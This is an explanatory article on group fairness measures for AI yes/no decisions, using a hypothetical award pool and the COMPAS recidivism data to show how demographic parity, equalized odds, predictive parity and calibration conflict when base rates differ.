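# Measuring group unfairness in repeated yes/no decisions by AI models

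## What is counted when a model makes many yes/no decisions about people?

Group unfairness measures compare the decisions an AI model makes about one group of people with those it makes about another. They apply when a model makes yes/no decisions about many people, such as whether to interview an applicant, approve a loan or grant a visa. Researchers, journalists and courts use them to check whether men and women, or black and white defendants, fare equally well. Different measures often give conflicting results for the same decisions because each calculates a different ratio from the same small table of counts.

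### People, decisions and outcomes

For each person, an analyst needs a group, such as sex or race, and the yes/no decision. Many measures also need the *true outcome*, which is the fact the decision should track, such as whether the person is qualified, as recorded in the data. The decision usually depends on whether a score, often a probability, is above a *decision threshold*. This threshold can vary. For example, if an employer with room for 2,000 candidates takes the 2,000 highest scores, the lowest of those scores sets the threshold.

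The true outcome is the hardest of these to obtain. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. When a record exists, it is often a stand-in, such as an arrest used as evidence that someone committed a crime, or a manager's rating used as a measure of competence.

In this hypothetical example, 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for an award. 500 applicants in Group A and 300 in Group B are qualified. A model decides on all 2,000 applicants as follows.

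| | Yes | No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, qualified | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Group A, unqualified | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Group B, qualified | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Group B, unqualified | 140 | 560 | 700 |

Each group's two-by-two table gives four rates. The *base rate* is the share of the group whose true outcome is positive, which is 50% in group A and 30% in group B. The *selection rate* is the share of the group who get a yes, qualified or not. It is 50% in group A (500 of 1,000) and 38% in group B (380 of 1,000). The *true positive rate* is the share of qualified people who get a yes. It is 80% in both groups (400 of 500 in A and 240 of 300 in B). The *false positive rate* is the share of unqualified people who get a yes. It is 20% in both groups (100 of 500 in A and 140 of 700 in B).

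So this model has the same error rates in both groups, but its selection rate is 12 percentage points higher for group A, entirely because the base rates differ.

Published figures can be hard to compare because papers use "positive" for different kinds of outcome. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, use the same table for parole, but there a positive is a failure, such as a new arrest. A false positive in the award pool is an unqualified person who gains an award, while on parole it is a person whom the algorithm marks as a risk but who would have stayed out of trouble. Berk and colleagues rightly call the labelling arbitrary, but it determines whether a false positive helps or harms the person.

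### Many people, or many calls

"Repeated" decisions can mean asking a model the same question about many people. In *ai sourcing is broken by design*, the hiring marketplace Jack & Jill describes making one language-model call per candidate, so 1,000 candidates mean 1,000 separate calls running in parallel. "Repeated" can also mean submitting the same file several times. A project at Dartmouth uses a language model to score millions of pairs of cover letters and job postings, and runs each pair more than once to see whether the scores agree.

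A group gap exists only across many people. If the model rejects a qualified applicant from group B, she is one of the 60 in the table, but her file doesn't show how often the model rejects qualified people from group A. When the model assesses each candidate in a separate call, no single call shows the gap either, because it contains only one candidate's file.

Submitting the same file several times measures *call-to-call noise*, the variation in a model's answers when the input is identical. In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) sent 9,450 requests twice to Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI sells for making decisions inside software. The *top answer*, the option with the highest probability, changed for 135 requests, or 1.4%. Five open models, run on local hardware one request at a time, repeated their answers exactly. Noise that affects both groups alike mostly averages out in rates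 calculated over thousands of people. It can still change the decision for an individual, so a different answer for one man and one woman proves very little.

### Real pools and matched sets

A real pool consists of actual applicants, borrowers or defendants. Sometimes their true outcomes are known, and an analyst can fill in the whole table. But the groups differ in many ways besides the group label, such as schooling, age, work history and usually base rate. A gap in selection rates reflects both these differences and the model's behavior.

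A *matched set* removes the mixture because it consists of copies of one file that differ only in the person's stated or implied group. Havinga's decision task used 70 yes/no questions that Tamkin and colleagues published in 2023, on matters such as loans, transplants and visas. Each question appears with every combination of nine ages, five races and three genders, which makes the 9,450 requests. If the woman's copy gets a yes and the otherwise identical man's copy gets a no, only the stated gender or random variation between calls can explain the difference.

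People invented for such a test have no true outcome, so there is no true positive rate to compute. A matched set also leaves out every group difference that reaches the model through the rest of the file. For example, if group B's real applicants have shorter work histories and the model favors long ones, swapping the group label will not reveal the resulting difference in decisions.

### The test-fairness debate of 1966–1976

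Most of the measures used today date from the 1960s and 1970s, decades before machine-learning researchers began studying fairness. The United States Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by larger employers and by federally funded bodies, including universities, and the tests they used to select people immediately came under scrutiny. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the decade of work that followed.

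T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, defined a test as biased if the single line that best predicts college grades from test scores for everybody predicts grades consistently too high or too low for some subgroup. She compared scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, with grades at three state-supported institutions and found little evidence of bias. Writing about employment in 1966, Robert Guion called it unfair discrimination when people equally likely to succeed in a job are not equally likely to be hired. He recognized that this definition is hard to apply because employers can observe whether the people they hire succeed, but no one can observe a person's probability of success.

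Critics objected that Cleary's definition ignored what happens to false positives and false negatives when base rates differ. Robert Thorndike proposed in 1971 that the number of people selected, divided by the number who are qualified, should be equal across groups. In 1973, Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates. The award pool meets Cole's condition, with a true positive rate of 80% in each group, but not Thorndike's. His ratio is 500/500 = 1.0 in group A and 380/300 = 1.27 in group B, so by his definition the decisions favour group B. Richard Darlington proved in 1971 that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is uncorrelated with group.

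The field devoted a journal issue to the subject in March 1976. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that research on quantitative definitions mostly stopped after that. In that issue, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick argued that parity criteria could permit the discrimination they were supposed to correct. Others, including Thorndike, had concluded that the choice of a definition depends on values, which statistics cannot supply. In 2001, Cole called the results of this work "ultimately disappointing".

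### The COMPAS dispute

The argument resumed in 2016 over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a Northpointe product that rates defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, an investigation published that May, reported that judges had cited the scores in sentencing decisions, and that the scores wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

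ProPublica's accompanying account of its method, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, gives the full counts for people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The reporters treated any score above "low" (5 or more) as a prediction of higher risk. The true outcome was a new arrest within two years, so a positive is something bad, as in the parole example. The base-rate percentages are calculated from the full counts.

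| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, higher-risk score | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, higher-risk score | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate of new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of higher-risk scores followed by a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica pointed to the false positive rates, and Northpointe replied that these took no account of the different base rates. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the developer, equivant, also alleges statistical mistakes, but its main claim is that the scale is equally accurate for both races and has *predictive parity*, meaning that a higher-risk score proves correct about equally often in each group. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) summarises the reply as an appeal to calibration, meaning that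 among defendants with the same score, the same fraction reoffended in both groups. Calibration is a stronger claim than predictive parity because it concerns every score, not just the people above one threshold. The 63% and 59% in the table fit Northpointe's defence fairly well but not perfectly, and ProPublica found that black defendants reoffended at higher rates in every risk category.

Both sides, then, could support their case from one set of counts. What they disagreed about was which ratio matters.

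Both ratios are only as good as the recorded outcomes used to calculate them. Arrests differ from offences, and if the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the base rate and both error rates change too. Thorndike had already criticised the earlier debate for assuming that the recorded outcome was a relevant, reliable and unbiased measure. ProPublica also made clerical errors when it linked scores to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a check of 400 random cases, 3.75% had mistakes.

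COMPAS also shows why real pools and matched sets measure different things. The score draws on 137 questions, none about race, so changing only the defendant's race in a matched set would not have changed any scores. Yet the real pool had false positive rates of 45% and 23%.

### From risk scores to decision models

COMPAS needed its own questionnaire and served one purpose, whereas a language model can take ordinary text, such as a CV or a loan application, and answer any yes/no question a developer writes. But chat models produce prose, so the surrounding software has to extract a decision from it.

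In September 2026 companies began to sell models that return answers without writing prose. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), by TypeSafe's founder, presented Jev as a model whose answers software can use directly to classify, route, score or branch. Perplexity, Cloudflare, IBM, Liquid AI and the developer Jared Palmer have released open models that answer the same kinds of question. Havinga calls these *decision models*. They return a probability for each option from a single pass through the network, and an application acts on the most probable one. But according to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to its product, a true/false question returns only a number between 0 and 1, so the developer has to choose the threshold.

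Such models already screen job candidates. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) reports that Jack & Jill uses a model called Jev to score 6,000 candidates for each open role and passes the top 2,000 to a second model. In a test across 150 roles, Jev's shortlists kept 94.6% of the candidates whom hiring managers later asked to meet, against 93.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the model it replaced. The difference was not statistically significant. The 94.6% is a true positive rate that treats a manager's request to meet a candidate as the correct outcome. It covers all candidates together, so comparing women with men would require a separate rate for each group.

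Applications differ in how much they review a model's answers. Havinga notes that without any review, the model's answer is the decision. In the documentation for his model, Kev, Palmer warns against using it for consequential decisions about people without human review. He adds that nobody has measured the biases of its base model or training data.

TypeSafe advertises Jev's probabilities as calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 70% should be right about 70% of the time. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, objects that calibration depends on the data as well as the model. Two companies can define spam identically but receive very different mail. Jev gives the same message the same probability at both, and that probability may be right on average for one company and wrong for the other. The same problem applies to groups of people. If 70% of the applicants given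 a probability of 70% succeed, the rate could still be 80% in group A and 60% in group B. Checking for such a difference requires recorded outcomes from that pool of applicants.

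## How is each measure of group unfairness defined?

A measure of group unfairness takes some share of group A, takes the same share of group B, and compares the two. The measures differ mainly in which people they count. An analyst can count everyone in the group, only people with the same true outcome, or only people who got the same decision or score. Researchers sort the measures into three families on this basis:

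- *Independence* means that people get a yes equally often whichever group they belong to.
- *Separation* means that people with the same true outcome get a yes equally often in every group.
- *Sufficiency* means that people with the same decision or score have a positive true outcome equally often in every group.

The notation P(yes | A) stands for the share of group A who get a yes, and P(yes | qualified, A) for the share of A's qualified members who do. The award pool described earlier gives these results:

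| Family | Measure | Group A | Group B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Demographic parity difference | 50% | 38% | 12 points |
| Independence | Impact ratio | 50% | 38% | 0.76 |
| Separation | Equal opportunity difference | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Separation | Equalized odds difference | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | 0 |
| Sufficiency | Predictive parity | 80% | 63% | Not met |
| None of the three | Equal accuracy | 80% | 80% | Met |

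So the same 880 awards satisfy separation but neither independence nor predictive parity, because the base rates differ.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls a measure *oblivious* if it depends only on the group, the true outcome and the decision or score. Every measure in the table is oblivious, so the eight counts of the award pool are enough to compute all of them. But the counts can't show why a gap exists. Suppose one model relies on applicants' past grades and another on postcodes that happen to correlate with race. If both models produce the same eight counts, they get the same result on every measure in the table.

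### Equal decisions (independence)

The *demographic parity difference* is the gap between two selection rates:

Demographic parity difference = P(yes | A) − P(yes | B)

For the award pool, the difference is 50% − 38%, or 12 percentage points. Calculating it requires only each person's group and decision, so an analyst can use it when nobody knows who is qualified, and on a matched set, where the people are invented. Any difference other than zero counts as a disparity, whatever its cause.

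The *impact ratio* divides the same two rates, with the most selected group at the bottom:

Impact ratio = P(yes | B) / P(yes | A)

Here the ratio is 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76. Under employment guidelines published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (2024), US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact, and a ratio above it as no such evidence. With group A's selection rate at 50%, group B would need a rate of 40%, or 400 awards, to reach 0.8. It has 380, which is 20 too few. Taking 25 awards away from group A would also raise the ratio to 0.8 (380/475), without giving group B any more.

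The cut-off is a rule of thumb, and the guidelines list exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged people in that group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the group's applicants atypical.

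Two pools can have the same difference but very different ratios. If 95% of A and 83% of B get a yes, the difference is 12 points and the ratio is 0.87, which is above the four-fifths cut-off. If 14% of A and 2% of B get a yes, the difference is still 12 points but the ratio is 0.14. The ratio also depends on whether the analyst counts yes or no answers, while the size of the difference does not. In the award pool, 50% of A and 38% of B get a yes, so the ratio is 0.76, below the cut-off. The rejection rates for the same decisions are 50% and 62%, and their ratio is 0.81, just above it.

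Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work by Dwork and others, make two objections to demographic parity. One is that selection rates can be equal even when applicants in one group are chosen less carefully. Suppose the awards in group A stay as they are, but the awards in group B go to 500 people drawn at random. Both selection rates are now 50%, but on average only 150 of B's 300 qualified applicants get an award, compared with 400 of A's 500. The other 350 awards in B go to unqualified people. Hardt and colleagues note that this can happen without ill will, for example when there is little training data on one group.

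Their other objection is that demographic parity rules out a perfect model when base rates differ. A model that made no mistakes would give awards to 500 people in A and 300 in B, for an impact ratio of 0.6. That is worse than the 0.76 of a model that gets 400 of the 2,000 applicants wrong. Berk and colleagues add that equal rates can do direct harm, for example if a court locks up women who pose no danger so that equal proportions of men and women go free.

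The objection about the perfect model depends on the recorded outcomes being accurate. If managers rated group B unfairly, the 30% base rate is wrong, and a model that matched their ratings perfectly would repeat the unfairness. Demographic parity doesn't use those ratings, so it would still show the gap. But having no gap doesn't prove much either. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that people rarely, if ever, think fairness has been achieved just because selection rates are equal.

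#### Conditional parity

*Conditional parity* requires equal selection rates only among people who are alike on stated factors, such as education or years of experience:

P(yes | same factors, A) = P(yes | same factors, B)

*Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) lists it as conditional demographic parity. It needs the group, the decision and a record of the factors, but no true outcomes. Suppose that 600 applicants in A and 360 in B have a degree in the award's subject:

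| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| With the degree | 420 of 600 get a yes (70%) | 252 of 360 get a yes (70%) |
| Without the degree | 80 of 400 get a yes (20%) | 128 of 640 get a yes (20%) |
| Everyone | 500 of 1,000 get a yes (50%) | 380 of 1,000 get a yes (38%) |

Conditional parity holds exactly, and the whole 12-point gap comes from the unequal number of degrees. Whether that excuses the gap depends on whether the degree is really necessary for the award. An organisation that wanted to keep group B out could demand a qualification that few people in B have, and an analyst who then conditioned on that qualification would find nothing wrong. The choice of factors therefore needs its own justification. As Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, an analyst can also condition every other measure on such factors, for instance by comparing true positive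 rates only among people with the same experience.

### Equal decisions given the true outcome (separation)

Hardt and colleagues introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity in 2016 as alternatives to demographic parity. *Equal opportunity* concerns people with the favorable true outcome. Those who would repay a loan should be equally likely to get one, whatever their group:

Equal opportunity difference = P(yes | qualified, A) − P(yes | qualified, B)

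The equal opportunity difference measures departures from a condition that Nancy Cole proposed for selection tests in 1973. For the award pool, it is 400/500 − 240/300 = 0. Under this measure, a model is unfair when qualified people in one group miss out more often than those in another. Decisions about unqualified people don't affect it. If the model gave awards to 420 of B's 700 unqualified applicants instead of 140, an unqualified person in B would be three times as likely to get an award as one in A, but the equal opportunity difference would still be 0.

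*Equalized odds* closes this gap by requiring both the true positive rates and the false positive rates to match. The equalized odds difference is the larger of the two gaps:

Equalized odds difference = the larger of
- the gap between P(yes | qualified, A) and P(yes | qualified, B)
- the gap between P(yes | unqualified, A) and P(yes | unqualified, B)

In the award pool, both gaps are 0. With the 420 extra-generous awards to unqualified people in B, B's false positive rate would be 60%, so the equalized odds difference would be 40 percentage points.

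In the COMPAS data, a positive is a new arrest, but Berk and colleagues explain that equal opportunity applies to whichever outcome is more desirable, which here is no new arrest. Among defendants with no new arrest, 55% of black defendants and 77% of white defendants had received a low score, a gap of 21 points before rounding. Among those who were arrested again, 72% of black defendants and 52% of white defendants had received a higher-risk score. The equalized odds difference is the larger of the two gaps, 21 points.

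A perfect model satisfies both definitions, whatever the base rates are. Hardt and colleagues also argue that equalized odds rightly puts the burden of poor prediction on whoever uses the model. If a lender's model works well for the majority and badly for a minority, the lender has to collect better data on the minority or accept more errors in both groups to meet this condition. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey of methods for reducing bias, counted 90 uses of equal opportunity and 52 of equalized odds, the stricter condition. Both remain in use for hiring software. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), on machine learning in human resources, includes them among its standard measures.

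Measuring separation requires more data than measuring selection rates, because the true positive rate depends on how many of the rejected people were qualified. It also means treating recorded outcomes, such as arrests or managers' ratings, as correct even if they are biased.

A model can also satisfy equalized odds without being accurate. A lottery that gives half of all applicants an award has, on average, a true positive rate and a false positive rate of 50% in each group, so it satisfies both equalized odds and demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues accept this, so they look for the most accurate model that meets their condition.

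### Equal true outcomes given the decision or score (sufficiency)

#### Predictive parity

*Predictive parity* starts from the people who got a yes and asks how many of them deserved it:

P(qualified | yes, A) = P(qualified | yes, B)

In A, 400 of the 500 awards (80%) went to qualified people, compared with 240 of 380 (63%) in B. An employer who learned that 37% of the award winners from B were unqualified, against 20% from A, might begin to give the award less weight when someone from B listed it, even if that person was one of the 240 who had earned it. Berk and colleagues describe the same risk for parole, where officials may take a prediction less seriously for one sex than for the other.

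Predictive parity is easier to check than separation in one respect, because it needs true outcomes only for the people who got a yes. A lender can compare how often approved loans went unpaid in each group. But this also means the measure misses everyone the model wrongly rejects. Suppose the model gave only 100 awards in group B, 80 of them to qualified people. A yes would be correct 80% of the time in both groups, so predictive parity would hold. But 220 of B's 300 qualified applicants would get no award, and the impact ratio would be 0.2.

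An analyst can also measure how often a no is correct. In the award pool, 400 of group A's 500 rejections (80%) and 560 of group B's 620 (90%) were of unqualified people. A no is therefore more reliable in group B than in group A, although a yes is less reliable.

#### Calibration within groups

*Calibration within groups* applies to the probabilities behind the decisions. For every probability s that the model gives:

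P(qualified | probability s, A) = s, and P(qualified | probability s, B) = s

The analyst needs each person's probability and true outcome, and enough people at each probability to estimate how often the outcome occurs. The analyst also has to check each group separately. For example, a probability of 73% for all 880 successful applicants in the award pool would be about right overall, but too low for A and too high for B.

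Predictive parity can fail even when calibration within groups holds, as Chouldechova points out. The award decisions could have come from the following probabilities, with a decision threshold of 50%:

| Probability given | Group A: people | Of whom qualified | Group B: people | Of whom qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 500 | 400 | 60 | 48 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 320 | 192 |
| 20% | 500 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
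| 10% | 0 | 0 | 600 | 60 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Every predicted probability is exactly right in each group where it occurs. Yet a yes is correct 80% of the time in A and 63% in B, because most of B's successful applicants are only a little above the threshold and all of A's are well above it, a difference that yes/no decisions don't record. Separation in the scores, by contrast, carries over to the decisions. According to Hardt and colleagues, if scores are independent of group among people with the same true outcome, the decisions satisfy equalized odds at any threshold.

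A calibrated model can also make very crude decisions. A model that ignored every application and gave everyone in A a probability of 50% and everyone in B a probability of 30% would be perfectly calibrated within both groups, since those are the base rates. With a threshold of 40%, it would give an award to everyone in A and nobody in B.

### Equal accuracy

*Equal accuracy* compares the share of all decisions that are correct:

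P(decision matches true outcome | A) = P(decision matches true outcome | B)

Checking for equal accuracy requires the full table of counts. In the award pool, 800 of the 1,000 decisions in each group are correct, so equal accuracy holds. This measure doesn't belong to any of the three families because it mixes people with different outcomes and different decisions. Berk and colleagues say that analysts seldom use it because it treats both kinds of correct decision as equally valuable, which they often are not.

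In the COMPAS data, the share of correct predictions is similar for black defendants (64%) and white defendants (67%), but the false positive rates are 45% and 23%. The errors about black defendants were mostly false alarms, while the errors about white defendants were mostly missed rearrests. Accuracy counts both kinds of error together, so it doesn't show this difference. Berk and colleagues define a separate condition, *treatment equality*, which requires the ratio of false negatives to false positives to be the same in every group. The award pool doesn't meet this condition, even though the model makes 200 mistakes in each group. In A, 100 qualified people don't get an award and 100 unqualified people do, while in B the numbers are 60 and 140.

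### How definitions vary between papers

In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) complain of the field's "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation". This is partly because a fairness definition usually states only that two rates should be equal. *Debiasing classifiers* (2020) notes that researchers then have to choose a function to measure the gap between the rates, and they choose different ones.

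Equalized odds, which involves two gaps, has the most variants. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a set of tests for GPT models, uses the larger gap. The Python library Fairlearn also does this by default, but can average the two instead. *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (2023) adds the gaps together. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* adds them with their plus and minus signs, and IBM's toolkit AIF360 averages the signed gaps under the name "average odds difference". *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) gives a formula for "Equalized Odds Difference" that contains only true positive rates, which makes it the equal opportunity difference.

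These choices matter. Imagine a second award model that treats group A as before but has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 40% in group B. It makes more mistakes of both kinds about B. Taking B's rates minus A's, the gaps are −10 and +20 points:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger of the two gaps | 20 points |
| Average of the two gaps | 15 points |
| Sum of the two gaps | 30 points |
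| Signed sum | +10 points |
| Signed average | +5 points |
| True positive gap alone | 10 points |

Five of these six results come from calculations published as equalized odds, and the sixth, the signed average, is closely related. The second model's selection rate in B is 49%, so its demographic parity difference is only 1 point and its impact ratio is 0.98.

The signed average is the most misleading of the six. If the false positive rate in B were 30% instead of 40%, the two gaps would cancel to give 0, even though the model would still be worse for B on both rates. AIF360's documentation nevertheless states that a value of 0 indicates equality of odds. *FairBalance* (2021) correctly states that a zero shows only that the two rates have the same sum in each group. In a discussion of Fairlearn's code on GitHub, one developer was "very surprised" that AIF360 let differences cancel out. AIF360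 also has a version that averages the absolute gaps, which would give 10 points here.

The sign matters for simpler measures too. Fidelity's *About Algorithmic Fairness*, the documentation for another software library, defines statistical parity as one group's selection rate minus the other's, so the first award model scores +12 or −12 points depending on which group's rate is subtracted. Wang and colleagues drop the sign, so their measure gives the size of the gap but not which group it favors.

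Some authors use ratios throughout. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) presents equal opportunity as a ratio of true positive rates, and equalized odds as a pair of ratios, one for false positive rates and one for false negative rates. For the second award model, B's true positive rate divided by A's is 70/80, or 0.88, which looks like a modest shortfall. For the same decisions, the ratio of false negative rates (the shares of qualified applicants whom the model rejects) is 30/20, or 1.5. Fairlearn also offers an equalized odds ratio, which by default is the smaller of two ratios, with 1 meaning equality. The second model would score 0.5. A score of 0 is the worst possible result on this ratio, although it is the best possible on the equalized odds difference.

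Sources use the names of these measures inconsistently. In *FairBalance*, EOD means equal opportunity difference, but in *Bias Begins with Data* it means equalized odds difference, although both papers calculate it from true positive rates alone. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* gives "disparate impact" as another name for demographic parity, while *AI Fairness 360* (2018), the paper that introduced AIF360, uses it for the ratio of two selection rates. Chouldechova uses it more broadly, for the unintended and disproportionate harm that a penalty policy does to a group.

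Predictive parity has a looser and a stricter definition. Chouldechova requires only that positive predictions be correct equally often in each group. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) also requires this of negative predictions. The award pool meets neither definition.

"Calibration" has at least three meanings. For Chouldechova, a score is well calibrated if people with the same score have the same chance of a positive outcome in every group. The score need not be a probability, so researchers can apply the term to COMPAS ratings from 1 to 10. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* calls this calibration parity and distinguishes it from "good calibration", where the score must also equal the observed frequency. If, in each group, half of the people given a probability of 70% were qualified, the model would have calibration parity, but that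 probability would be too high for both groups. Anthis and colleagues use "calibration" to mean equal precision, also called predictive parity. The probabilities in the award example are perfectly calibrated within each group, but decisions based on them would fail calibration in this third sense, because their precision would be 80% in one group and 63% in the other.

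## Why do the measures conflict when base rates differ?

When base rates differ, the measures are linked arithmetically, so closing one gap between groups usually creates another. The award model, for example, has equal error rates in both groups, but its selection rates differ by 12 points and its awards are less reliable in group B. No model that picks qualified applicants better than a lottery could remove both of these differences while keeping its error rates equal.

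### What makes up a selection gap

Write p for a group's base rate, TPR for its true positive rate and FPR for its false positive rate. Some of a group's yeses go to qualified people and the rest to unqualified people, so:

Selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

For group B, this is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. To see what the base rates contribute to the gap between A and B, imagine group A with B's error rates. Its selection rate would be p_A × TPR_B + (1 − p_A) × FPR_B. Moving from A's real rate to this imaginary one changes only the error rates, and moving from there to B's real rate changes only the base rate. Adding the two steps gives:

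Selection gap = p_A × (TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − p_A) × (FPR_A − FPR_B) + (p_A − p_B) × (TPR_B − FPR_B)

If people with the same true outcome get a yes equally often in both groups, only the base-rate part of the gap remains. It equals the difference in base rates times TPR_B − FPR_B, which measures how well the model tells B's qualified applicants from its unqualified ones. In the award pool it is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, the whole 12-point gap. The gap would be 20 points with a perfect model, because TPR_B − FPR_B would be 1, and zero with a lottery, because it would be 0.

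Matsui Smola and Smola use this identity to show that the selection gap plus the equalized odds difference must be at least the difference in base rates times (TPR − FPR), whichever group's TPR and FPR one uses. The award model's total is 12 + 0 = 12 points, exactly the minimum. A designer can shift unfairness from the selection rates to the error rates, but can bring the total below 12 points only by making the model worse at telling qualified applicants from unqualified ones. By their formula, if the model kept equal error rates and halved its selection gap to 6 points, it would be wrong about at least 28% of applicants, compared with 20% now.

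In the COMPAS counts, 59% of black defendants had a higher-risk score, compared with 35% of white defendants, a gap of 24 points. The same identity splits this gap into about 10 points from unequal true positive rates, about 10 from unequal false positive rates, and 3.5 from unequal base rates. Base rates also constrain the error rates, so the 3.5 points don't capture their full effect.

### How base rates constrain error rates

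Chouldechova worked out the constraint. Let PPV (positive predictive value) stand for the share of yeses that are correct, the quantity that predictive parity compares. In a group of N people, N × p × TPR yeses are correct and N × (1 − p) × FPR are wrong. The number of wrong yeses for each correct one is also (1 − PPV) / PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

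The term p / (1 − p) is the odds that a member of the group is qualified, which are 1 in group A and 0.43 in group B. Suppose an organization wants 80% of qualified applicants in each group to get an award, and 80% of each group's awards to go to qualified applicants. The false positive rate is then 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% in group A and 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 8.6% in group B. Under any model that meets both targets, an unqualified applicant in A is more than twice as likely to get an award as one in B.

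In the COMPAS data, the odds of a new arrest were 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, a ratio of 1.63. So if higher-risk scores had been equally reliable for both races (predictive parity), and the same share of those later arrested had received them, the false positive rate would still have been 63% higher for black defendants. It was actually 91% higher, mainly because black defendants who were later arrested were also more likely than their white counterparts to have higher-risk scores. Predictive parity therefore made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable, as Chouldechova points out, but not the particular imbalance that ProPublica found. With equally reliable scores, the false positive rates could have matched if the true positive rate had been 39% lower for black defendants than for white defendants, but many more of the black defendants who were later arrested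 would then have had low scores.

### Three settings for group B

An organization that can't meet every criterion still has a choice about which one to meet. Keep group A's decisions as they are, and suppose the model ranks group B's applicants by score. Each possible threshold for B gives a pair of error rates, and together these pairs form a curve. Here are three points on one such curve:

| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Awards | Correct awards | Impact ratio | Criterion met |
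|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 20% | 500 | 80% | – | – |
| Group B, strict | 56% | 6% | 210 | 80% | 0.42 | Predictive parity |
| Group B, middle | 80% | 20% | 380 | 63% | 0.76 | Equalized odds |
| Group B, lenient | 90% | 32.9% | 500 | 54% | 1.00 | Demographic parity |

With the strict setting, award holders in A and B are equally likely to be qualified, but a qualified applicant has an 80% chance of getting an award in A and a 56% chance in B. With the lenient setting, each group gets 500 awards, but nearly half of B's go to unqualified applicants. The base-rate part of the selection gap still favors A by 11 points. The total gap closes only because qualified and unqualified applicants are now both more likely to get an award in B than in A.

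Moving from the strict to the lenient setting gives awards to 102 more qualified and 188 more unqualified people in B. Mistakes about B rise from 174 in the strict setting to 200 in the middle one and 260 in the lenient one. The strict setting is therefore the most accurate, but it also has the largest gaps in selection rates and true positive rates.

Berk and colleagues give a similar example about parole. Their imaginary algorithm has false positive and false negative rates of 40% for both sexes, but men fail on parole more often than women. As a result, a prediction that someone will succeed is wrong 40% of the time for women and 57% for men. They then retune the predictions for men until this figure is also 40%, and the men's false negative rate falls to 20%, half the women's rate. This retuning removes 200 false negatives without adding any false positives. Changing the threshold alone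 would not normally do that, so the example also assumes better predictions for men, an improvement that the three settings for group B don't need.

### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

A model that gives probabilities faces a similar conflict before anyone chooses a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions:

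- The probabilities are calibrated within each group.
- Qualified people get the same average probability in both groups.
- Unqualified people get the same average probability in both groups.

"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" proves that a model can meet three conditions together only if the base rates are equal or the data allow perfect prediction. The conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people with positive outcomes, and equal average scores across groups for people with negative outcomes. Separation is stricter than the two conditions on averages because it requires the whole distribution of scores to match, so the theorem also rules out combining calibration with separation outside those two cases.

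The proof is short. If probabilities are calibrated, they add up to the number of qualified people in the group, so the group's average probability equals its base rate. Let x be the average probability for unqualified people and y the average for qualified people. In the award pool:

Group A: 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

Group B: 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3

If x and y are the same in both groups, they must satisfy both equations. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every unqualified person gets 0% and every qualified person gets 100%. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical, and many values of x and y would satisfy them.

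The calibrated probabilities given earlier for the award pool show what happens otherwise. Qualified applicants get an average probability of 68% in A and 53% in B, and unqualified applicants get 32% in A and 20% in B. Each group satisfies its own equation, but the averages differ between the groups for both qualified and unqualified applicants.

Equal base rates make it possible to meet the three conditions, but they don't guarantee it. One way to meet them is to give everyone the shared base rate as their probability, but a decision-maker can't use those scores to distinguish between individuals. Kleinberg and colleagues also note that the result doesn't depend on how the scores are computed. A panel of human judges who estimate probabilities faces the same constraint.

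### Conflicts between any two families

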